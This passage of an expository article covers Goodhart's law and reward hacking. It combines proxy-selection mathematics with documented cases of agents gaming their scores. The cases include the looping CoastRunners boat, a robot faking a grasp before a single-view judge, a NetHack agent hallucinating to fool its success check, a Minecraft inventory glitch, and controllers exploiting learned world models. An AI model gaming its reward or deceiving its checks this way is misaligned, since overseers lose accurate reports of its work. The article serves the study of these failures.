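where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the fraction is one half. The best of a million candidates then has a proxy of about 6.9 and an expected true value of about 3.4. Choosing directly by true value would have given 4.9, so selection on the proxy obtains about 70 per cent of the possible gain. The winner is only half as good as it looks, but it is still very good.

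*Embedded Agency* suggests that Bayesian reasoning largely deals with this kind of failure. Multiplying each score by the fraction above gives the correct expected true value. This discount leaves the ranking unchanged if all the scores are equally noisy, but it can change the winner if the noise differs. For example, a score of 5 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected true value of 2.5, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 3.2.

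The outcome is very different when large errors are more common. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. One error in a million is then greater than 1,000, so the winner of a million candidates typically has an error of about that size. No true value drawn from a normal distribution will come close to that. The winner's expected true value is about 0.003, barely above that of a candidate picked at random.

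The table compares these cases with an exponentially distributed error, which exceeds x with probability exp(−x). The true value has a standard deviation of 1 in every case, and the figures are approximate.

| Error | Proxy of the best of a million | Its expected true value | Proxy of the best of a trillion | Its expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.9 | 3.4 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Exponential | 15 | 1.0 | 29 | 1.0 |
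| Exceeds x with probability 1/x² | 1,000 | 0.003 | 1,000,000 | 0.000003 |

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of the top and bottom rows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is thinner than every exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the required proxy score rises. If the error is instead heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to its ordinary average.

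El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a case where the error follows an exponential distribution and the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Stricter selection improves the true value at first, then stops making a difference. The expected true value starts at 0.5 and levels off at 0.58 when the average error is 1, or at 0.9 when the average error is 0.1.

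When the error is heavy-tailed, some selection still helps. In the 1/x² example, keeping the top sixth of candidates by proxy raises the average true value from 0 to about 0.8. Keeping only the top 8 per cent raises it to about 0.65, and keeping the top one in a million loses almost all of the gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors have tails of this kind. If the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.9, one should keep about the top half. At 0.99, one can keep just the top 14 per cent, and keeping just the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

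#### When the error depends on the true value

All these results assume independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If G and N are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected true value of candidates whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Their theorem assumes that the true value varies more than the error, which makes a + c positive. The expected true value then keeps rising with m even as the correlation between proxy and true value among the selected candidates shrinks towards zero, an outcome they call benign.

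The result is much worse in another constructed case, where the true value is never negative and averages 1, and large errors are most likely where the true value is close to 0. In one version, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², and the expected true value at threshold m is about 1/m². At a threshold of 10, it is about 0.01. Surprisingly, the expected true value falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. If the probability is 1/x³, the expected true value at the same threshold is about 0.001.

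Light-tailed errors do not guarantee a good result if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. To reach a proxy score of 10, a candidate needs either a true value of 10 or an ordinary true value and an error of around 9. Both are very rare, but the second is far more likely, so almost all the candidates that reach 10 have ordinary true values. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected true value as 0, but the formula implies 1, because the noisy candidates with true values near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. In either case, stronger selection eventually stops helping.

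To test which of these cases real scorers resemble, Kwa and colleagues used two fairly small reward models to score random strings and text written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, but a sample of tens of thousands gives little evidence about the most extreme inputs. Other researchers had nevertheless measured over-optimisation in reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and true value are dependent. They also prove that a KL penalty alone cannot guarantee a good outcome when the error is heavy-tailed.

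Selecting the top scorer on a noisy measure does not make the winner look like noise, because the winner is one of the candidates and can be no stranger than what their source produces. For example, if an essay wins because of a marking mistake, it is still an essay. A bounded score also limits the size of the error, since a confidence between 0 and 1 cannot be wrong by more than 1.

### Variables that the proxy leaves out

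The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad. The others move because they usually compete with the scored variables for resources such as money, space or time, and an optimiser will give up all of an unscored variable for a tiny gain in the score. If a variable competes with nothing, optimising the objective doesn't push it in any direction.

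*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states this as a theorem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Each attribute has a minimum, and a constraint limits how much of them the world can contain in total. The proxy rises with each attribute it counts, but it leaves out at least one. An agent changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, its highest possible value.

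Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the resources this frees to raise an attribute the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

#### Four goods and one budget

Suppose four goods share a budget of 4, and the true value is the sum of their square roots, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. An equal split gives one unit of each and a true value of 4. A proxy that counts only the first two goods equals 2 at this split. The proxy reaches its maximum of 2√2, or about 2.83, when those two goods get two units each and the others get none. The true value is then also about 2.83, down from 4, because the other two goods contribute nothing.

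The true value falls by 0.14 in the first half of the move and by 1.03 in the second. At the halfway point, with 1.5 units of each counted good and 0.5 of each neglected one, the proxy is 2.45 and the true value is 3.86. Someone who checked the result there might think that the proxy was working well enough.

The proxy might also have tracked the true value well in the past. If people had always split the budget equally, the true value would have been exactly twice the proxy, whatever the size of the budget. The two would have been perfectly correlated because a larger budget raised all four goods together, but the correlation fails once an agent moves resources from one good to another.

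This failure fits two of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. It is extremal, because the agent leaves the range of allocations anyone had observed. It is also causal, meaning that an intervention breaks the relationship between measure and goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example from text. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length. Selecting for that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

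Their fourth category, adversarial Goodhart, requires another agent that exploits the measure for its own goals. Their example is the story of officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed the snakes.

#### Losses without limit

In the four-goods example, the true value can't fall below 2.83 while the agent maximises the proxy, because no good can fall below 0. The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives two conditions under which maximising the proxy pushes the true value below any given level. The first is that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or very undesirable. The second is that at least one neglected attribute can fall low enough. They also prove a converse, that if the first condition fails, an agent can maximise some incomplete proxy while the true value repeatedly returns above a fixed level.

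An example with two attributes, a and b, shows how much true value can be lost for a small gain in the proxy. Suppose a + b can be at most 0 and the true value is −exp(−a) − exp(−b), so the harm from a shortage of either attribute grows rapidly. The proxy includes only the first term, −exp(−a). At a = b = 0, the proxy is −1 and the true value is −2. At a = 5 and b = −5, the proxy has risen to −0.007, while the true value has fallen to about −148. At a = 10 and b = −10, the true value is about −22,000. As a rises further and b falls to match, the true value keeps falling without limit, even though the proxy can never rise more than 1 above its starting value.

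In the four-goods example, the shift is harmful because of diminishing returns or rising costs. If the true value were simply the number of units, two extra units of one good would fully make up for the loss of two units of another, and the true value would stay at 4. The argument also fails if the goods don't compete, if the proxy counts everything that matters, or if the agent stops early.

One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to make the agent leave the neglected attributes as they were. With a budget of 6 instead of 4, an agent under this rule could raise the two counted goods from one unit each to two and leave the others at one, which brings the true value to 4.83. They admit that it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

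The other way is to keep updating the proxy. At each stage the person chooses the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. Suppose the first two goods start at 0.25 units each and the others at 1.75, for a true value of 3.65. If the proxy counts only the first two, the true value rises to 4 as the split becomes equal. The person can keep this gain by stopping the agent there; otherwise the agent continues and the true value falls to 2.83. The guarantee requires that the agent waste nothing and change the world slowly compared with how often the person can respond.

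The neglected-variables argument predicts strange states, at least where variables can become extreme. It fits the image generators whose backgrounds became sparser when training rewarded other things. But an extreme value doesn't have to look odd. If the neglected variable is a report's honesty, its minimum may be a false report that looks normal.

### When a proxy is safe from hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask what a proxy would need in order to be safe to improve. Write J(π) for the average total reward of a policy π, counting later rewards for less. Two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

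J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Changing from policy π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. Because ties are allowed, a proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable but useless.

One example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1. A proxy that scores the attic and bedroom at 1 each and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that scores only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the attic is instead worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that scores each room at 1 is still safe. It becomes unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5)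 above the kitchen alone.

A safe proxy can easily become unsafe once the robot can randomise. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is one example. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true measure. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen has a lower proxy score, 0.5, but a higher true score, 1.5.

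Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every small variation around some policy, any two unhackable reward functions must either rank all the policies identically or include one that is constant. The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Suppose a robot divides its time between the attic, the bedroom and standing idle. The true reward is 1 per minute in either room, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and only 0.9 for the bedroom. Replacing one minute in the attic with 1.05 minutes in the bedroom raises the true reward by 0.05 and lowers the proxy by 0.055. When small adjustments in every direction are available, any real difference in the weights allows a swap that raises one reward and lowers the other.

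The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score almost as high as possible on the proxy, or only those that almost always choose the same action in each state. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues found that there is always a useful unhackable proxy that doesn't merely copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the idea to world models, corrects this result slightly by showing that it fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action) all lie on one straight line.

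Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict. It treats a tiny disagreement between the proxy and the true reward the same as a catastrophe. It also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. A hackable proxy may therefore do no harm in practice, and the theorem doesn't describe the worst policies. Even a bad policy can lead to a familiar state, such as an ordinary house whose kitchen the robot has left dirty.

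A looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts, is closer to what a developer needs to know. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than a reference policy already in use. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on the reference policy. In the four-goods example, the allocation that maximises the proxy has a true value of 2.83, which is worse than the equal split's 4. But if the policy in use wasted three-quarters of the budget and left 0.25 units of each good, its true value would be 2, and maximising the flawed proxy would be an improvement.

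## What agents do to game worlds when they maximise a score

An agent that plays a game can't set the pixels on its screen. It chooses a move, the game's rules turn the move into a new state, and the scorer adds its points to a total:

R = Σ_t γ^t · r(s_t),

where s_t is the state at step t, r is the scorer, and γ is a number of at most 1 that makes later points count for less. Only reachable states enter this sum. A screen of static might score higher than any other image, but that makes no difference if no sequence of moves produces it.

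The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which allow about 10^308 different memory states. Agents usually see its screen as a greyscale picture of 84 by 84 pixels. There are more than 10^16,900 such pictures, so the console can display almost none of them. Attacks on Go programs face a similar limit, since every position has to arise from legal moves. But an agent that trains inside a learned imitation of a game, as one did with VizDoom, can meet states that the real game never produces.

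An environment also differs from a blank canvas in two ways. Points accumulate over time, so a small repeated reward can outweigh a large one that comes once, as at the stepping stone described earlier. A search can also reach states that the game's programmers didn't know about.

### Loops and bugs under a hand-written score

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent on this score, assuming that it would reflect how well the agent raced (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, OpenAI, 2016). The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored 20 per cent higher on average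 than human players, and higher than anyone could by finishing the course normally.

Suppose each target is worth 100 points, the boat hits three targets in each 10-second circle of the lagoon, and a boat that completes the course hits 40 targets. Finishing the race then earns 4,000 points, while circling earns 30 points per second. Circling passes the race total in less than two and a half minutes, and every further circle widens the gap.

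DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning a payment along the way that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Such payments leave the best policy unchanged if they are "potential-based", which means that each one has the form

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the states before and after a move and Φ is any function of the state, such as the distance covered along the track. With γ equal to 1, the payments round any closed loop add up to zero, because the boat loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Targets that reappear break this rule, since a boat can return to where it started with more points than before. The simulated cyclist of 1998 rode in circles for the same reason.

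A person watching the CoastRunners agent would recognise everything in any single frame. Only over a minute or so of play would they see a strange, repetitive pattern that nobody would have asked for. Of the three meanings of "unrecognisable", the orderly but alien one fits the agent's behaviour, though not the picture.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, that one can't judge such a reward without also studying the environment. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon. Their collection includes a similar case from StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units. Some of these units have shields that recover over time. The agents learned to spare units they could have destroyed, wait for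 their shields to recover, and then attack those units again.

In one example, from the arcade game Q*bert, the screen starts to behave abnormally. The player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents for the game with an evolution strategy, a simple search that needs no gradients. In each round the program made 798 copies of a network with about 1.7 million weights, added random noise to each copy's weights, and had each copy play one game. The next round started from a weighted average of the 50 best copies.

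One agent learned to jump off the pyramid when an enemy was right beside it, which made the enemy follow. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the cycle.

Another agent found a bug. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the second round. The platforms began to blink and the score rose quickly, reaching almost a million points by the time limit. The best of three training runs averaged 263,242 points, compared with 12,775 for the best run of a rival evolution strategy given the same computing time. No single game scored close to that average. The trick worked in only eight of 30 test games with slightly different starts, and those eight, at nearly a million points each, account for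 almost all of the average.

A person watching this game would see a flashing pyramid and a character hopping about without apparent purpose. This looks more like noise than the boat does, but the game still draws its usual platforms and characters, so the result is again orderly but alien. The points counter scored the agent, and it recorded exactly the points that the faulty program awarded.

A search may never find such a state, even if it is reachable. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most of the runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues settled on diving to the sea floor and firing left and right until the oxygen ran out. This policy played poorly and used no exploit, but it was easy to find and much better than random play, and small random changes to it rarely led to anything better.

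### A learned score, frozen or kept up to date

When the score comes from a learned reward model, the agent can exploit the model's errors as well as any loops and bugs in the game. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how much it matters whether the reward model keeps learning while the agent trains.

Their reward model learned from pairs of clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long. An annotator marked the better clip in each pair, and the model fitted the formula

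P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards it predicts for the two clips, added up over their steps. In most of the experiments the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more game points. This let the researchers compare the learned reward with a known true one. A full training run lasted 50 million steps and used 6,800 comparisons, which covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

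Comparisons of this kind lose information. A clip worth 11 points beats one worth 10 just as a clip worth 100 does, so the model has trouble learning how large a reward is. It may also learn only roughly when a reward arrives, because the formula uses totals over whole clips. If the model assigns the reward to the moment just before the character picks up a key, an agent could approach the key, step back and approach again, collecting predicted reward each time without ever touching it. Ibarz and colleagues identify such imprecise timing as a source of exploits.

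In the normal procedure, the annotator kept judging new clips of the agent's play, and the reward model kept learning from those judgements. For comparison, the researchers took the reward model from the best run in each of nine games, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Training curves for three games show the predicted reward rising while the actual game score plummeted.

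The frozen models came from successful runs, so they had been good enough for the agents that trained alongside them. A new agent can behave differently and encounter errors that no earlier comparison corrected. In the normal procedure, the annotator soon sees an exploit in the clips and marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance under that procedure, but found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. The other six games show that even a frozen model doesn't always lead to collapse.

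New labels could not help when the annotator's preferences differed from the game score. When people replaced the program that supplied the labels, the reward model failed to match the game score in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes do better by letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit.

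All of these agents played on normal Atari screens, so none of the results looked like noise. Someone watching a clip of under two seconds might well think the play was ordinary, if not very skilful, and would need the game score or a longer clip to see what was wrong. The closest of the three meanings is therefore the ordinary-looking fake.

### The hand in front of the object

A learned reward can also fail because the people judging the agent see too little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented the method of learning from pairs of clips that Ibarz's team later used. The robot mentioned earlier was trained this way, and it learned only to appear to grasp an object because the person choosing the better of two clips saw it from a single viewpoint.

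A flat picture doesn't show depth, so a hand some way in front of a ball can look almost the same as a hand around it, although only the grip requires control of the fingers. The hand can cover the ball from any point on the line between the camera and the ball, so a search that starts from random movements will probably find one of these positions long before it finds a working grip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

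This is the clearest example of an ordinary-looking fake, because a person saw a convincing picture of success. The limits of the environment helped to make it convincing. The robot could not produce static because it could only move a hand, so every picture showed a hand near an object. A search over pixels, scored by the same judges, could have produced static, but people would not have mistaken it for a grasp.

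### A goal that existed only on the screen

In the grasping case, the human judge had a misleading view. An agent can also change the input to an automatic check, as happened in NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that can draw its world in text characters. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) is the original source of the story, which Dharna and colleagues retell.

Klissarov and colleagues wanted to give an agent some common sense about the game. They had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens.", and trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent then maximised

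r = α₁ · r_int + α₂ · r_task,

where r_int is the reward for messages, r_task is the reward for completing the task, and the two α's are weights. They also divided the reward for a message by a power of the number of times it had already appeared in that game. If the power is 1, a thousand repeats of one message pay about 7.5 times as much as a single appearance, instead of a thousand times as much. This makes circling for easy rewards, as in CoastRunners, much less profitable.

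The message reward was a remarkably good proxy for playing well. An agent trained on it alone scored higher in the game, killed more monsters and survived longer than one trained on the game score itself.

In one task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this without human demonstrations. With both rewards combined, the agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of games (Dharna and colleagues give 40 per cent). But when the researchers watched the games, they found that it almost never left the first level.

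An agent playing NetHack was given the task of reaching a character called the Oracle. Instead it survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters appear as other characters. It then approached another monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent lived long enough, the monster would appear as the Oracle. The program that checked for success detected the Oracle's symbol next to the player and marked the task complete.

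Waiting matters because the game picks each appearance at random. Suppose it chooses among 400 characters with equal probability and changes the monster's appearance every turn. The chance of seeing the Oracle at least once is then about 39 per cent after 200 turns, compared with 0.25 per cent on any single turn. An agent that killed the monster at once would lose nearly all of that chance.

A person glancing at the final screen would see the Oracle beside the player, as the task required. Only someone who knew to look for the word "Hallu" at the bottom would notice the trick. The agent used randomness on the screen to produce this fake, but the result looks ordinary.

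An agent trained only on the task reward didn't find this trick. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that the message reward gave the agent new abilities, which it could use to exploit the check. They call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to bad behaviour when combined. Small changes to the training also affected the outcome. When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 while barely changing their meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. It could also do the task, though less often, when success while hallucinating no longer counted.

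A similar fault appeared in Minecraft, a building game in which players gather materials and craft tools. According to Dharna and colleagues, an agent at OpenAI received a reward when a new item appeared in its inventory. It discovered that clicking on a recipe and quickly closing the inventory made the item appear without being crafted. The fake item would again look ordinary to a person viewing the inventory, but the agent could not use it. After collecting the reward for a crafting table, the agent still had no table on which to make a pickaxe.

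But another version of the agent, which had started from recordings of the first few minutes of human games, learned to craft properly and did not get stuck in this way. Crafted tools let it earn larger rewards later, while phantom tools could not. This suggests that a fake is less attractive when the agent's later rewards depend on having the real thing.

Dharna and colleagues infer from their cases that the more capable an optimiser becomes, the less people can rely on the usual constraints. The NetHack agent supports this, since it had to survive for a long time before it could cheat. But they selected the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is. The nine Atari games that Ibarz's team used are a better sample for that, though a small one.

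### Agents rewarded for surprise

Some researchers reward agents for meeting things that they can't predict, in the hope that this will make them explore. This is the one scorer here for which noise really is the ideal input. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as

r_t = −log p( φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t ),

where x_t is what the agent sees, a_t is its action, φ is a network that summarises the next view, and p is the probability that a learned predictor gave to what actually followed. In practice they used the squared error of the prediction. A new room is surprising at first, but after many visits the agent can predict it, so the reward fades and the agent has a reason to move on.

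Surprise caused by randomness never fades in this way. Even a perfect predictor can't predict how a coin will land, and its average surprise equals the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. The table shows the reward an agent would get with a perfect predictor for three kinds of television picture, each with 84 by 84 pixels and brightness between 0 and 1. For simplicity, the reward is applied directly to the pixels.

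| What the television shows | Average squared error | Average −log p |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture every time | 0 | 0 |
| All black or all white, at random | 1,764 | 0.7 |
| Static, with 256 shades of grey | about 590 | about 39,000 |

Under the logarithmic version, the highest-scoring picture possible is static in which every pixel independently takes each shade equally often, because nothing has higher entropy. Under squared error, a screen that flashes between black and white scores three times as high as static. So even a reward for unpredictability favours noise only if it measures unpredictability in a suitable way.

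Burda and colleagues tested the idea in a maze of nine rooms with a reward for reaching the last one. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents reached the goal consistently after long training. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) gives a starker account of the same experiment, in which the agent learns to switch channels forever instead of moving.

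Burda's team mentions only random channels on this television, though people often picture it showing static. Literal noise appears in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), where one action replaced about half of what the agent saw with random numbers. An agent rewarded for squared prediction error visited far fewer places with the noise than without it. Another agent, whose reward allowed for the part of the error due to chance, explored almost as well as it had without noise.

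In the 2021 experiment, the agent's view contained actual noise because the researchers had installed a source of it, which they confined to part of the view. The surroundings were an ordinary maze, in which the agent kept pressing one button.

Burda and colleagues built their television because the effect had not appeared in their experiments on ordinary games, where curious agents often played well. In Breakout, hitting more bricks creates more complicated patterns, while losing the game brings back the familiar starting wall. Without seeing the score, curious agents outscored random play in 70 or 75 per cent of 48 Atari games, depending on the type of summary network. When two curious players faced each other in Pong, however, their rallies eventually grew so long that the emulator broke, cycling randomly through background colours and no longer responding to the players. The players had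 made the screen unpredictable, but the colour changes came from a limit in the emulator, and there is no evidence in the experiment that the players had learned to aim for them.

The collection by Dharna and colleagues also describes an agent that got stuck in Pokémon Red without any special television. Its programmer rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left the first house and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new combinations. To a person, it would look as if the player had stopped playing. After the programmer raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent explored the rest of the map.

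## When the agent exploits its own model of the game

The bug in Q*bert was part of the game, so the points it produced were real. But an agent that trains or plans inside a world model can collect points that exist only in the model's predictions. Developers accept this risk because letting a half-trained robot practise on real objects is slow and can be dangerous.

### A Doom room learned from recordings

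*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) uses a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. This score is hard to fault, since the designers wanted the player to survive.

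The experiment had five steps.

1. An agent that chose its actions at random played 10,000 games, and the researchers recorded its actions and the screen.
2. A network with 4.4 million parameters learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers from which it could roughly redraw the frame.
3. A second network, with 1.7 million parameters, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. It based these predictions on the current numbers, the player's action and its own memory of the game so far.
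4. A controller with only 1,088 weights chose each action from the 64 numbers and the second network's memory. An evolutionary search adjusted these weights to make the player survive longer in the imagined game.
5. The finished controller played the real game.

The second network predicts several possible futures with a probability for each, and the program draws one at random. A single average prediction would work badly, because a monster either shoots or doesn't, and the average of the two is a frame that never occurs.

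The imitation was good in many ways. The player moved left when the controller chose left, walls blocked the player, and several fireballs could cross the room at once on sensible paths. But the imitation did not reliably keep track of the number of monsters.

### Monsters that never fired

In early experiments the controller found a way of moving that, in some imagined games, kept the monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. No way of moving has these effects in the real game.

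Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could exploit the model. It reached situations unlike those in the recordings, where the model's predictions were wrong. It could also read the second network's memory, which they compare to letting a player see the game engine's internal state as well as the screen. The search could therefore look for movements that put this memory into a state where no fireball would follow.

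This resembles the search for fooling images, except that it adjusts how the agent moves instead of a set of pixels. A person watching the imagined game would see a Doom room rather than noise, with monsters standing idle and perhaps a fireball vanishing in mid-air. Errors in the world model can make the agent imagine such impossible events, but they wouldn't happen in the real game, where the same moves would soon get the player killed.

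A setting called temperature controlled how random the imagined game was. The table gives the average survival time at each temperature and how much survival times varied between games.

| Temperature in training | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
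| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | none | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the controller usually reached the maximum score of 2,100 in the imagined game but did no better than random play in the real one. Choosing among the five controllers by imagined score would have selected the one that did worst in the real game.

A temperature of τ raises the probability of each option to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the model gives a monster a 1 per cent chance of shooting at each step, a game of 2,100 steps will have about 21 shots at a temperature of 1 and 38 at 1.15. At 0.5 there will be about one shot in every five games, and at 0.1 practically none.

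Ha and Schmidhuber report that at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters failed to shoot, no matter what the player did. This failure differs slightly from the one in which fireballs went out, because the controller needed no trick. Almost any way of moving earned the maximum score, so the search did not favour controllers that could dodge.

Added randomness brings the fireballs back. It also makes tricks less reliable, because the model may respond differently each time, so a movement that prevents one shot may not prevent the next. With the randomness setting at 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one. Fireballs moved less predictably, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. A controller that could cope with this did better in the real game than in training, and its average score of 1,092 beat the top public leaderboard score of 820. At 1.30, the imagined game was too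 hard to learn much from, although the controller's scores in the real game varied less.

### When two policies change places

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a precise definition of this kind of failure. Let J_T(π) be the average total reward of policy π when the environment follows the true rules T, and let J_M(π) be its average total reward under the learned model M. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

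J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_M(π) < J_M(π′).

The first policy is better in reality, but the second looks better in the model.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per trip until it breaks down. It can take the left corridor, which is safe, or the right one, where each trip has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it. The learned model swaps the two risks. Its prediction for a single trip is never off by more than 5 percentage points, but it ranks always taking the right corridor above always taking the left.

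How serious this mistake is depends on how much later points count. If each step's points are worth γ times those of the step before, the effective horizon h, roughly the number of steps that matter, is 1/(1 − γ). The safe corridor is then worth h, and the risky one is worth h / (1 + 0.05 · (h − 1)).

| Effective horizon | Left corridor, true value | Right corridor, true value | Loss from trusting the model |
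|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 83.2 |

With the same small error in its model, the agent loses 5 per cent of the possible reward over the shortest horizon and 83 per cent over the longest.

#### Large and small sets of policies

The paper proves a more general version of the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that covers world models as well as rewards. If the set of policies includes every small variation around some policy, any model that neither ranks all policies equally nor ranks them in their true order must reverse the order of at least one pair. As with rewards, restricting the set to policies close to the best doesn't prevent this.

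At each policy, the proof compares two gradients, which are the directions of change that raise the true value and the value in the model fastest. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. A step forwards and a step backwards along that change give two policies that the model ranks the wrong way round. If the gradients point the same way everywhere, the two values rank all policies identically.

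Choosing from a short list of policies doesn't always prevent reversals. For rewards, a short list nearly always allows a safe proxy that isn't a copy of the true ranking, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that world models have no such guarantee. Even a list of two policies can be exploitable, as in the example of the robot with two corridors.

The paper's own counterexample is less alarming. It has two states and three policies. The first policy earns a point at every step in either state, the second earns points in only one of the states, and the third never earns any. The first policy comes top and the third comes bottom, whatever the rules for moving between the states. Every model therefore gives the correct ranking, so no model can differ from it in a harmless way. This disproves the general guarantee without showing a model that gives a misleading ranking. It is still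 an open question when a short list is safe.

#### The safe horizon

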